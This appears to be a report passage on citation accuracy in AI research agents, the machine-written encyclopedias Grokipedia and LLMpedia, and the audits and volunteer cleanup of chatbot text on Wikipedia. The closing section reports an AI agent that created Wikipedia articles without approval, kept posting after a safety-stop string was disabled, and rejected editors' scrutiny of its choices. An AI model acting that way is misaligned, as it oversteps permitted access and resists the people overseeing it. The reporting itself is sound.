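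The role of memory is hard to measure because a remembered fact and a retrieved one can look identical. To tell them apart, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact in the source passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If every passage about the Eiffel Tower said it opened in 1861, a model that still answered 1889 must have used its memory.

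When a source's date was replaced with a false one, six small open models answered from memory instead for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims tested, and the larger models in one family generally did so more often. The two models tested with false dates only 2 to 5 years off relied on memory for 4.6% and 8.5% of claims, compared with 8.2% and 13.3% for the standard change of 18 to 40 years. The four largest models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, so a citation was almost no evidence that the date came from the source. In about a quarter of cases, one of these four, with 14 billion parameters, gave the false date but added the real one and objected to the source.

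The experiment covers only cases where a model's memory overrides a source, not where it fills a gap. The models tested are much weaker than those in current commercial agents, for which the rate is unknown.

Telling an agent to admit what it cannot find can make it too cautious. Zhan and colleagues tested agents on 50 short factual questions, 25 of which had no answer. Google's agent recognised none of the unanswerable questions. Alibaba's Qwen agent recognised 72% of them and Salesforce's 80%, but neither answered any of the 25 answerable questions correctly. An encyclopedia could tolerate some excess caution, since a missing fact is better than a false one, but it could not tolerate an agent that leaves out most of the article.

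### Citations added after the sentence

A model can write a sentence first and then look for a page to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) called this post-rationalization and tested for it by adding text from a model's answer to a page the model had not used. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on small open models with better controls.

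In their example, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

The untrained baseline model moved its citation in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions with Wikipedia sources, and for 3% on a set with web sources. Training that rewarded correct answers did not reduce the rate. The test shows that these models sometimes choose citations by matching words. It is reasonable to infer that they wrote the answer before looking for a source, but the test does not show this directly.

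In the larger systems, citations often support only part of a sentence. For example, an AI-Q researcher wrote that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, but the press release the researcher cited contained only the first figure. The percentage came from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article, which the researcher did not cite.

Developers can make this harder by tying the citation to the claim during writing. *Dr.Credit* requires the agent to enclose the exact words a source supports inside the citation tag, and does not allow a bare marker at the end of a sentence. An agent following this format would have to decide whether "0.5%" belongs inside the tag for the press release. It could still decide wrongly, so a check after writing may be necessary.

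### Pages the agent did not read

An agent can cite a page after reading only an extract of it in the search results. Yu and colleagues call this surface-level skimming. They describe agents that keep rewording a query when the extract lacks the answer, without opening the page. In Singha Roy's study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 rarely opened the pages they cited.

The passages that agents copy from web pages may be reliable. Hirsch and colleagues compared passages copied by AI-Q and MS-Agent with the full text of the pages and found that only 3.8% and 6.4%, respectively, had lost context they needed. The greater risk is probably that a correction or qualification of the passage appears elsewhere on the page.

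Reading more seems to help if the agent reads the right parts. In a separate experiment by Singha Roy's group, Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports without further searching. Revision alone hardly improved their scores on an expert checklist. When the models were given the full cited documents, Luna's score rose by 4.1 points and Sonnet 5's by 9.7. When they were given only the passages for and against each main conclusion, between a tenth and a fifth of the text, the scores rose by 4.4 and 12.0. The checklist measured general quality, not citation support. *Dr.Credit* has a simpler safeguard, which allows the agent to cite only pages it has successfully opened.

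If the best source is a printed book or a page behind a paywall, the agent may settle for a free page that repeats part of it. Developers often deliberately block their agents' access to paywalled pages. *VeriTrace* (2026) states that its agent does not read anything behind a paywall or login. Al Kalbani's tests with library logins showed how much access affects what an agent finds, but how often an agent without access substitutes a weaker source is still unknown.

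Agents also choose poor sources when no paywall is involved. For its account of Apple's Face ID, OpenAI's o3 agent repeatedly cited a third-party website instead of Apple's security paper. A rule to look for the original document might have prevented this, but library access would not have. When an agent finds works it cannot open, it could list them so that an editor with library access knows which ones to get.

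## Encyclopedias written by machine: Grokipedia and LLMpedia

Most benchmarks and audits cover a few hundred machine-written articles at most, but two machine-written encyclopedias are far larger. Grokipedia, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI), has over six million articles with citations to web pages. In the research project *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three language models write about 1.3 million articles from memory, without searching. Comparing the two helps to separate what search contributes from what a model already knows.

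### How Grok writes and edits the articles

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. The company's language model, Grok, wrote some of them afresh and adapted others from Wikipedia. Musk, who accuses Wikipedia of left-wing bias, explained days later that the team had told Grok to work through Wikipedia's top million articles and change their content. xAI has not published Grok's instructions or its method of choosing sources, so researchers have to work backwards from the finished articles.

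Readers cannot edit articles directly, but they can submit corrections through a form. Since version 0.2, released in November 2025, Grok has approved or rejected these suggestions and added the approved ones to the text. Grok also proposes edits itself and decides whether to accept them. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis of the edit log by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Grok's own proposals jumped in December 2025 and came to make up more than three quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two thirds of its own proposals, compared with 70% of the suggestions from people.

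These rates suggest that Grok does not automatically approve its own proposals. In one case it proposed adding to a congresswoman's entry that she had refused a television interview, then rejected the addition as a minor personal conflict. But review by the same model is a weak check on facts, because a model that lacks a fact when it proposes an edit probably still lacks it when it reviews the edit. On 31 January, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the Jeffrey Epstein files had never mentioned him, although a batch released the day before mentioned him several times.

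DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found essentially no decisions after 25 April 2026. In the first months after Grokipedia's launch, Grok had typically decided on a suggestion in about three minutes. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including several asking Grok to record SpaceX's stock market launch in June. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

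They found a second problem in the log itself. On 14 March, xAI appears to have rewritten the whole encyclopedia. Each suggested edit is tied to a highlighted passage, and the rewrite broke many of these ties, so the site relabelled accepted edits as rejected. Nine of the ten edits approved in launch week for the entry on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to contain them. The Tow Center collected its data before the rewrite, so anyone who repeats its analysis from the live site will get a different answer.

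Updates resumed in September 2026, and version 0.3 followed on 30 September. Depending on its date, a study may therefore have sampled the launch version, the March rewrite, the frozen text or the current version.

### Copied and rewritten articles

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the total, within three days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia's. One of the two is a part-time contractor for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, but they did the study independently.

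Grokipedia labeled 56% of the articles as adapted from Wikipedia. The researchers split the texts into short passages and used software to score how similar each passage was in meaning to the nearest one in the other encyclopedia's article. On this scale, where 1 means the same content, labeled articles averaged 0.90 and the others 0.77. Some unlabeled articles were copies too. The entry on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India repeats Wikipedia's opening word for word, including the slip "Commissioned on 1996", without crediting Wikipedia.

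Grok tended to rewrite the stronger articles. In a random sample of 30,000, those that software rated as Good or Featured Articles were far more likely to lack the notice, while short and weak articles mostly stayed close to Wikipedia. Rewriting the weak articles would have helped readers more, because they had more room for improvement. Subject matter may explain the pattern, since Grok mainly rewrote biographies and articles on politics, history and society. Of the articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% overall.

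Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) began a similar comparison in the same week, in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 covers nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles, according to Trinity College Dublin, one of the two universities involved. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*, write that the study found about a third of the Grokipedia entries closely resembled Wikipedia's and Grok had substantially rewritten the rest. The rewritten entries were longer but had fewer references per word. The share of rewritten articles is higher than in the November study, probably because Grok tended to rewrite heavily edited articles.

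### What Grokipedia cites

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of about 880 websites that they have often discussed, with a verdict on each. Triedman and Mantzarlis used it to check the citations in both encyclopedias. Sites the editors consider generally reliable received 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while generally unreliable ones received 2.9% and 5.4%. Only 0.6% of the Wikipedia articles cited a blacklisted site, compared with 5.5% of the Grokipedia articles. Among articles without the adaptation notice, the figures were 0.9% for Wikipedia and 11.7% for Grokipedia.

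Longer articles with more citations have more chances to include a bad one, so comparing articles exaggerates the difference. The list also reflects Wikipedia's preferences, although ratings from outside Wikipedia showed a difference in the same direction. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations. The best-known bad citations, 42 of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 of the conspiracy site InfoWars, are a tiny fraction of the total, but Wikipedia cited neither site.

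Some of Grokipedia's sourcing is circular. More than 1,000 citations led to conversations with the Grok chatbot that users had shared on X. One of them is cited for a sentence in the opening section of the entry on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. The user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok ended its answer by describing some of the dirt as speculative. A checker that compared the sentence with the cited page would pass it, since the page contains the claim. By September 2026, Grokipedia was also citing itself. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found 269 links to grokipedia.com in 29 of the 1,000 articles they examined.

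Their study covers the Wikipedia articles with the most revisions and the Grokipedia articles with the same titles, which together contain nearly 600,000 citations. The model Gemini Flash 3.6 sorted each citation into one of eight types. The researchers then repeated the analysis on 200 of Wikipedia's Vital Articles, a list of core topics that volunteers choose. The table gives the results from September 2026 as percentages of all citations, except in the last row.

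| Type of source | Wikipedia, most revised | Grokipedia, most revised | Wikipedia, Vital Articles | Grokipedia, Vital Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 26.7 | 9.9 | 61.8 | 35.8 |
| News | 43.5 | 30.9 | 11.4 | 8.9 |
| Government | 8.2 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 13.1 |
| Charities and think tanks | 4.3 | 11.8 | 4.0 | 11.7 |
| Companies | 7.1 | 12.2 | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Encyclopedias and other reference works | 7.0 | 13.4 | 10.4 | 15.6 |
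| Opinion | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Posts by private individuals | 1.4 | 6.6 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 20.5 |

All eight types differ in the same direction in both samples, so the pattern does not depend on choosing heavily edited articles. The types do not rank sources by quality, and a government report may be a better source than a newspaper. Classification errors cannot easily explain the large shortage of academic sources, because human coders and the model agreed closely on what counts as academic. They disagreed mostly about neighbouring types, such as opinion and think tanks.

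Triedman and Mantzarlis seem to have found the opposite, since 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites were academic, compared with only two of Wikipedia's. But they classified websites, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the works cited. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations in the later study link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and others name a printed book without a link. A count of academic websites misses all of these. The articles whose sources differed most included those on the Holocaust, Joan of Arc and George Washington, subjects that many books cover. A system that works from free web pages would produce this result, but xAI has not disclosed enough to confirm the cause.

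Grokipedia adds citations at a nearly constant rate of about 21 per 1,000 words, whereas Wikipedia's rate varies widely between articles. The researchers say this pattern is consistent with a mechanical quota but doesn't prove there is one. Human editors have reason to cite unevenly, because a disputed biography needs more support than the plot of a television series.

They compared 69 Grokipedia articles from November 2025 with the same articles in September 2026. Overall, length and citation density hardly changed, but the share of news sources fell by 3.6 percentage points and that of reference works rose by 2.5. Some articles changed much more. Lionel Messi's went from 427 citations to 193, and the article on Islam grew from about 20,700 words to 34,500. Most of the changes probably date from before late April, because Grokipedia was frozen for much of the period.

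Neither group tested whether the cited pages support Grokipedia's sentences, so there is no citation support rate for Grokipedia to compare with the 39% to 77% that PwC's auditors found for commercial models.

### Slant as a matter of weight

Most research on Grokipedia's politics concerns wording and emphasis. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. For example, both report that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law against most abortions in 2019, but Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, rated the writer of Grokipedia's sentence as almost certain to support conservatives and gave the Wikipedia version a probability near zero.

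The researchers calculated each biography's lean as the average probability that its author supports conservatives, minus the average probability that its author supports liberals. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans but only 53% of Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, those with more conservative voting records had biographies that leaned further right on both sites, but the increase was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Relative to Wikipedia, liberals' biographies thus moved left and conservatives' moved right. The pattern was the same in November, after the March rewrite.

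Across 98,013 biographies of all kinds, the average shift was close to zero. Republicans whose races received at least $100,000 from Musk's political committee showed no significant extra shift, though a small one would be hard to detect with only 27 of them. The classifier also cannot distinguish taking a politician's side from describing their positions, so an article that describes more positions could score as more partisan. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of 1,394 article pairs, describes earlier work that found both encyclopedias mostly framed topics from the left, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia.

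DeWine's description as a pro-life advocate is presumably accurate and easy to source, and a citation audit would pass both sentences. The articles differ in how much weight they give a fact and where they put it, which Wikipedia's neutrality rule covers. Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed that the launch version's entries on the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, and the congresswoman Pramila Jayapal gave more prominence to controversies than Wikipedia's did.

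In an experiment for LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski told their models to write as a left-leaning, a neutral or a conservative author on the same topics. On the Dutch colonisation of Southeast Asia, the left-leaning version used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" more often, and the conservative one wrote more about development. The share of checked claims that were right differed by at most 3.6 points between any two versions. A checker that looks at claims one at a time would therefore have trouble finding a slant.

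### Entries that people checked by hand

Reporters have looked closely at individual entries, and so have the people the entries describe. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, found many entries nearly identical to Wikipedia's, with faults where they differed. Grokipedia had copied Wikipedia's article on the singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021, citing a 2017 article that could not have reported his death.

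Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, wrote in November 2026 that he had two entries, one of which merged his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name. He called the articles overlong, badly written and often out of date. In *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (Savage, 2026), *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage reports that his entry got the basic facts of his life right, but he objects to politically slanted errors elsewhere in it.

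In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes a different kind of error. Her Grokipedia entry stated that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The claim was false, but Grokipedia had a source for it, and another writer had repeated it in written testimony to Congress. As with the newspaper's count of seven deaths in the viaduct example, a support check would have missed the error, but someone who knew the events spotted it at once.

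Some of the favourable judgments come from the same critics. Adair wrote that Grokipedia adds content and context that Wikipedia often lacks, and that it can balance articles that need it. His example was a section on criticism in his own entry. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now a critic of it, found correct information in his entry that Wikipedia did not have, along with invented errors. DiResta and Robertson write that many of the articles are well structured and thorough. Triedman and Mantzarlis preferred Grokipedia's entry on the actress Ellen David because it summarised her roles and listed them in a table, whereas Wikipedia put them all in one long sentence.

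These reports show that certain kinds of error and improvement occur, but not how often. The subject of an entry is an excellent judge of its facts but checks only one article, and people who find mistakes have more reason to write about their entries than people who find none. Subjects also care how an article portrays them. The Russian philosopher Aleksandr Dugin, whom many regard as an extreme nationalist, said that his Grokipedia entry was better than his Wikipedia one, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy. No study has yet taken a random sample of what Grokipedia adds and asked experts how much of it is both right and worth including.

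Grokipedia may also have improved Wikipedia indirectly. Leung and Strumpf, cited by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that pages with a Grokipedia counterpart attracted more readers and more human editing after Grokipedia launched. Editing increased more where the two articles were less alike.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

LLMpedia began with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, proposed headings for an article on him, then wrote it with links to other subjects. Software removed duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer" from the linked subjects, and the model wrote an article on each one that remained. The links in those articles supplied more subjects, and the process repeated until the model had written about a million articles. Two open models, from DeepSeek and Meta,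 wrote about 120,000 each from the same starting point. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections, so the contents of such an encyclopedia depend heavily on which model writes it.

Saeed and Razniewski checked a sample of articles. A model extracted up to ten single claims from each. Software then looked up evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's content could not bias the search towards pages that agreed with it. Another small model, GPT-4.1-nano, marked each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide from the evidence. The table shows the results with the subject's Wikipedia article as evidence. The first column counts the links between Vannevar Bush and the subject.

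| Links from the starting subject | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Articles checked | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

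As distance increases, a smaller share of subjects have a Wikipedia article, which indicates that they are more obscure. The share of supported claims also falls, from 94% to 56%. The 94% comes from only ten articles, but the drop is still almost 29 points when measured from the second row. The share of refuted claims never exceeds 2%.

The researchers conclude that the model asserts no more falsehoods about obscure subjects than about famous ones, and that the evidence doesn't cover what it knows. The figures cannot establish this, because if a model invents the birthplace of a minor official, Wikipedia usually won't mention it and the claim will count as unverifiable. At six links, the share of claims that are true could be anywhere between 56% and 99%. In a later description of the site, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), they write more cautiously that the evidence cannot separate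 little-known facts from plausible inventions.

Some claims that Wikipedia can't verify are true. Its page on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics supported four of ten claims in the LLMpedia article and left six undecided. The software confirmed five of those six using other vetted websites. Vetted websites were less conclusive for 311 subjects with no Wikipedia article, where they supported 57.6% of claims, refuted 0.6% and left 41.8% undecided.

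The judge model adds some error. A person reviewed 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, and judged 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 unverifiable. The count of refuted claims is therefore the least reliable of the three, but support falls with distance by much more than errors of this size could explain. A newer or larger model would probably also recall more.

### What search adds

On well-known subjects, an article written from memory can do well when checked. Saeed and Razniewski compared LLMpedia with Grokipedia on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited topics, checking both with the same method.

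| Evidence | Encyclopedia | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | LLMpedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| Wikipedia | Grokipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| Vetted websites | LLMpedia | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Vetted websites | Grokipedia | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |

LLMpedia scored higher even though Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's. The comparison probably favors LLMpedia, because its articles averaged about 2,000 words and Grokipedia's about 7,400, and a longer article contains more details that the evidence may not mention. A true statement that Grokipedia took from a page outside that evidence would count as unverifiable. The two encyclopedias also used different models, so the result does not isolate the effect of search. It does show that an article on a famous subject can be mostly right without any search, and that looking up sources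 does not guarantee a more accurate article.

The case for search is stronger for obscure subjects. A model that reads a page can report facts it never learned in training and cite a source that the reader can open. LLMpedia offers neither benefit, so an editor who received its article on a subject six links from the starting point would have to research every claim. Under Wikipedia's rules, the editor could keep only the claims for which they found a published source.

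LLMpedia has no version written with search, so it can't show how many more claims an agent would get right on the same subjects. The *MagTrace* tests on magnetic materials compared writing with and without search, and one round of searching roughly doubled the score for sound citations. But agents did worse on less popular subjects in Wiki Live Challenge, which suggests that search works least well where a model's memory is weakest. If an agent finds only one page with little information about a minor official, it should write a short article, and if it finds none, it should write nothing. LLMpedia's method has no step that stops it from writing when sources are missing, and LLMpedia warns that some of its subjects may not exist.

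## What happened when model-written text reached Wikipedia

Unlike Grokipedia and LLMpedia, Wikipedia has human editors who can reject a bad article. Since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, these volunteers have had to deal with a growing amount of text that contributors copied from chatbots. The most careful record of that text comes from Wiki Education, which teaches people to write for Wikipedia, mostly students doing university coursework. By its own count, it brings in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia.

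### Wiki Education's audit

In the first half of 2025, two Wiki Education staff members kept finding signs of chatbot use in participants' articles, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Other editors can easily fix these style problems, but the staff were more worried about whether the text was accurate. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, which Wiki Education published in January 2026, describes how they checked.

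Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, chose Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text, and ran it on all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, about 6%. None of the 178 dated from before ChatGPT's launch, and the share flagged rose from term to term afterwards. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles by hand.

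Only 7% of the 178 flagged articles, about a dozen, cited invented sources, fewer than expected. The rest cited real, relevant sources. However, more than two thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning they contained plausible sentences whose cited sources did not include the information. In most of the 178, nearly every cited sentence failed.

That last finding is much more serious than the two-thirds figure. A single unsupported sentence can make an article fail, and many human-written articles would fail too, since even in Wikipedia's gene articles the sources supported only 71% of cited statements. But when the sources support almost none of an article's cited statements, an editor can't repair it by correcting a few sentences.

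Wiki Education's staff moved recent articles back to sandboxes (practice pages outside the encyclopedia), cut others down to stubs and proposed the worst for deletion. Other editors cancelled several of these deletion proposals, although Wiki Education considered the articles entirely made up. The cleanup took far more time than the writing probably had. Wiki Education concluded that its staff could have researched and written the articles themselves in less time than it takes to verify a chatbot's version.

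### What the audit could not measure

The audit did not include a sample of the 2,900 unflagged articles for comparison, so the failure rate for the human-written ones is unknown. Beginners also misread sources when they write without AI, so some of the faults might have occurred anyway. But inexperience is unlikely to explain articles in which nearly every citation failed.

The staff also read only the articles that the detector flagged. The detector can easily catch a chatbot's answer pasted in unchanged, but it may miss a draft that someone has rewritten after checking each claim. The flagged articles probably overrepresent careless use, so the audit can't give a failure rate for everyone who had help from a model.

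There is good evidence that Pangram rarely flags ordinary human writing. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Mississippi, working with Ross, ran it on student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's launch, without giving it the dates, and it classed all of them as human. The test didn't cover text that a person wrote and a model polished, or machine text that someone had disguised. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of light edits and missed more than 96% of machine rewrites that had been altered to look human. Wiki Education gets the service free from Pangram's makers, which is a reason to be a little cautious about its praise. That doesn't affect the verification failures, which staff found by reading the sources.

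Most of this text came from novices using chatbots, and many of the articles date from years when chatbots often answered from memory. A model that writes from memory and then adds plausible references would produce this pattern, in which the cited sources exist but don't contain the claims. Research agents do better, though PwC's audit found that they still fall well short of Wikipedia's requirements. Wiki Education's results therefore reflect what the public was submitting to Wikipedia, and are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

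### Asking authors for the passage

From autumn 2025, Wiki Education ran its participants' edits through Pangram in near real time and emailed anyone whose text it flagged. In the second half of the year this produced 1,406 alerts, 314 of them on live articles. Most of the others came from early exercises in sandboxes. Pangram raised false alarms on bibliographies and outlines, so the organisation turned off the emails for those exercises and began stripping out formatting before sending text to the detector. A few participants triggered alerts by copying chatbot-written sections that other people had added to existing Wikipedia articles.

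Based on the earlier trend, the staff had expected about 25% of participants to add chatbot text to live articles. About 5% of the 6,357 new editors who took part that autumn did so. The emails and the new training probably explain some of the difference, but every participant received the training, so there is no untrained group for comparison. Some participants may instead have learned to disguise the text.

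Wiki Education's July 2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, reports that the flagged share of students' text peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%. That figure seems to include work in sandboxes, where most of the alerts arise, so it does not contradict the 5%. Wiki Education says it has no good way to estimate how much machine-written text Pangram misses, so part of the fall could come from text that got past the detector.

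According to the update, after an alert staff remove the flagged text if it is in a live article, then ask its author to confirm every claim by quoting the source paragraph it summarises. The text may go back only if the author can do this, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Wiki Education treats an alert as a reason to check the sources, not as proof that a chatbot wrote the text.

This procedure has several advantages over arguing about who wrote a paragraph. It gives the work to the person who added the text, as Wikipedia's verifiability policy already does. It is also fair to someone whom the detector wrongly flagged, because an author who used the source can find the passage again. A dishonest author could ask a chatbot for a quotation, but a reviewer with the source can search for the exact words. Among teachers who received alerts about their students and answered an end-of-term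 survey, 87% found the alerts somewhat or very useful.

One of those teachers, the art historian Oliver Wunsch of Boston College, said at a public discussion in September that "without exception" he could find some way in which a flagged text failed verification. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises the discussion. This is one teacher's account, and it is easy to find some failure in a text, for the reason given above. Still, it covers courses taught after the audit, so the problem had not gone away. Wunsch also noticed that chatbots tended to use free web pages rather than authoritative books and paywalled scholarship.

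At the same event, Ross said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that connecting a specific claim to a specific source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". The traces of research agents show the same problem to a lesser degree. The agents had often retrieved the right page but cited another.

Wiki Education has since designed an exercise in which students pick an article containing text that Pangram flagged in an earlier term, read the cited source and try to verify the text. It is also rebuilding its peer review around the same task.

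### The volunteers who clean up

Most editors are not in a course supported by paid staff, so volunteers handle model-written text on the rest of English Wikipedia. Some of them founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023, after several noticed what 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* describes as unnatural writing with clear signs of machine authorship.

At first those signs were easy to spot. Articles by early versions of ChatGPT were full of phrases such as "stands as a testament" and sometimes ended with a section on why the subject mattered. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a machine-written summary of an interview that the project's co-founder Ellia Lebleu gave to *IEEE Spectrum*, describes how the clues have become subtler. By 2025 the volunteers were looking for sentence patterns that are not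 proof on their own but together can suggest machine writing. They also look at behaviour, since a person can't write five articles of several thousand words in five minutes.

Sourcing faults have changed too. Lebleu said that wholly invented references have become rarer now that chatbots can search, but that citations that don't support the claim are extremely common. This matches Wiki Education's audit. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, gives an example from the project's own page. A machine-written passage in the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real but off-topic German and French works, and the French one was about a different organism.

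Lebleu worked with Pangram to estimate how much model-written text Wikipedia receives. Pangram's detector flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts on English Wikipedia in late 2025, and 15% to 16% in early 2026. Lebleu regards these as minimum figures, because the detector raised no false alarms on text from before ChatGPT. The share may have fallen because of new rules, or because the detector misses text from newer models. An earlier study, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), used other detectors and flagged just over 5% of newly created English articles, with smaller shares in German, French and Italian. The study set its detectors to wrongly flag 1% of older articles, so up to about one percentage point of its 5% could be false alarms. It also counted only articles, while Lebleu's figures include drafts, many of which reviewers will reject. Part of the rise from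 5% to 20% therefore comes from counting drafts.

People can recognise machine-written text, but Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* warns volunteers not to trust their instincts too far. It cites research in which heavy users of language models judged correctly about 90% of the time. Because most new pages are still human-written, even that accuracy would produce many false accusations. Suppose 150 of 1,000 new pages came from a model and a volunteer judged 90% of each kind correctly. The volunteer would tag 135 machine-written pages and 85 human-written ones, so nearly four in ten tags would be wrong. The guide therefore recommends checking the citations and the author's other edits, and asking the author politely before anything else.

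Since September 2026, English Wikipedia's editing page has shown a warning when someone pastes text that contains hidden data from a major chatbot. Another filter, added that month, looks for citations that a chatbot may have supplied.

Machine-written text can also enter Wikipedia as a cited source. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites whose content comes largely from models. According to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), Wikipedia has found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. Many of these references would pass a check of whether the source supports the claim.

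### Translations by paid contractors

Translating Wikipedia articles with a language model can go wrong, even though it looks safer than writing them with one because the facts and citations already exist in another language. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes one such case, a dispute over the Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit that pays contractors to translate articles this way.

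The association had published more than 1,500 articles. A job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their length. The association's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, says that translators are paid by the hour and have no fixed quota.

Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid picking out bad ones, and quickly found errors. A draft on the French La Bourdonnaye family cited a book page for the family's origin, but the page did not mention the family. Some translations had swapped sources or added sentences with no source. In the article on the French Senate election of 1879, whole paragraphs cited unrelated material. Other editors complained that some of the translators had poor English and did not read through their own work. Nobody published an error rate for the 1,500 articles, so the frequency of these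 faults is unknown.

Editors decided not to ban the association. They ruled that any of its translators who receives four justified warnings within six months for adding text that fails verification will be blocked if it happens again. Other editors may then delete what the blocked translator added, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

Zimmermann accepted that errors "absolutely do occur". He said that some of the bad cases involved translators whose output was unusually high for the time they worked, which in hindsight was a warning sign. The association now has translators run each finished draft through a second model to look for differences from the original. Zimmermann says this adds to human review and that early results are promising, but he has published no figures. He also objected that the sanctions apply only to his translators, when the same standard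 could apply to everybody.

### An agent with its own account

In the first week of March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began editing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created new ones, including "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". The account belonged to an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude through OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without a person directing each step. This is the Wikipedia case closest to a research agent writing encyclopedia articles.

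The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls the article on Long Bets a competent summary, good enough to pass a casual review but not an expert one. Volunteers who check every new page recognised the writing as a model's and reported it on 6 March. The agent then disclosed on its user page that it was an AI and promised to verify its own sourcing. An editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety stop in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account for creating articles without approval, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Wikipedia has allowed automated accounts since 2002, but only with permission and under a person's supervision.

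The argument afterwards drew far more attention than the articles. Blocked accounts can normally still write on their own discussion page. When an editor asked the agent there about its purpose, it answered at length and named a person it said was its operator. The stop string no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the code. The agent then posted a complaint about the conduct of the editor who had used the string, and editors removed its access to the page as well. On a separate blog, it objected that nobody should have doubted its choices, since "the edits cited verifiable sources" (quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*).

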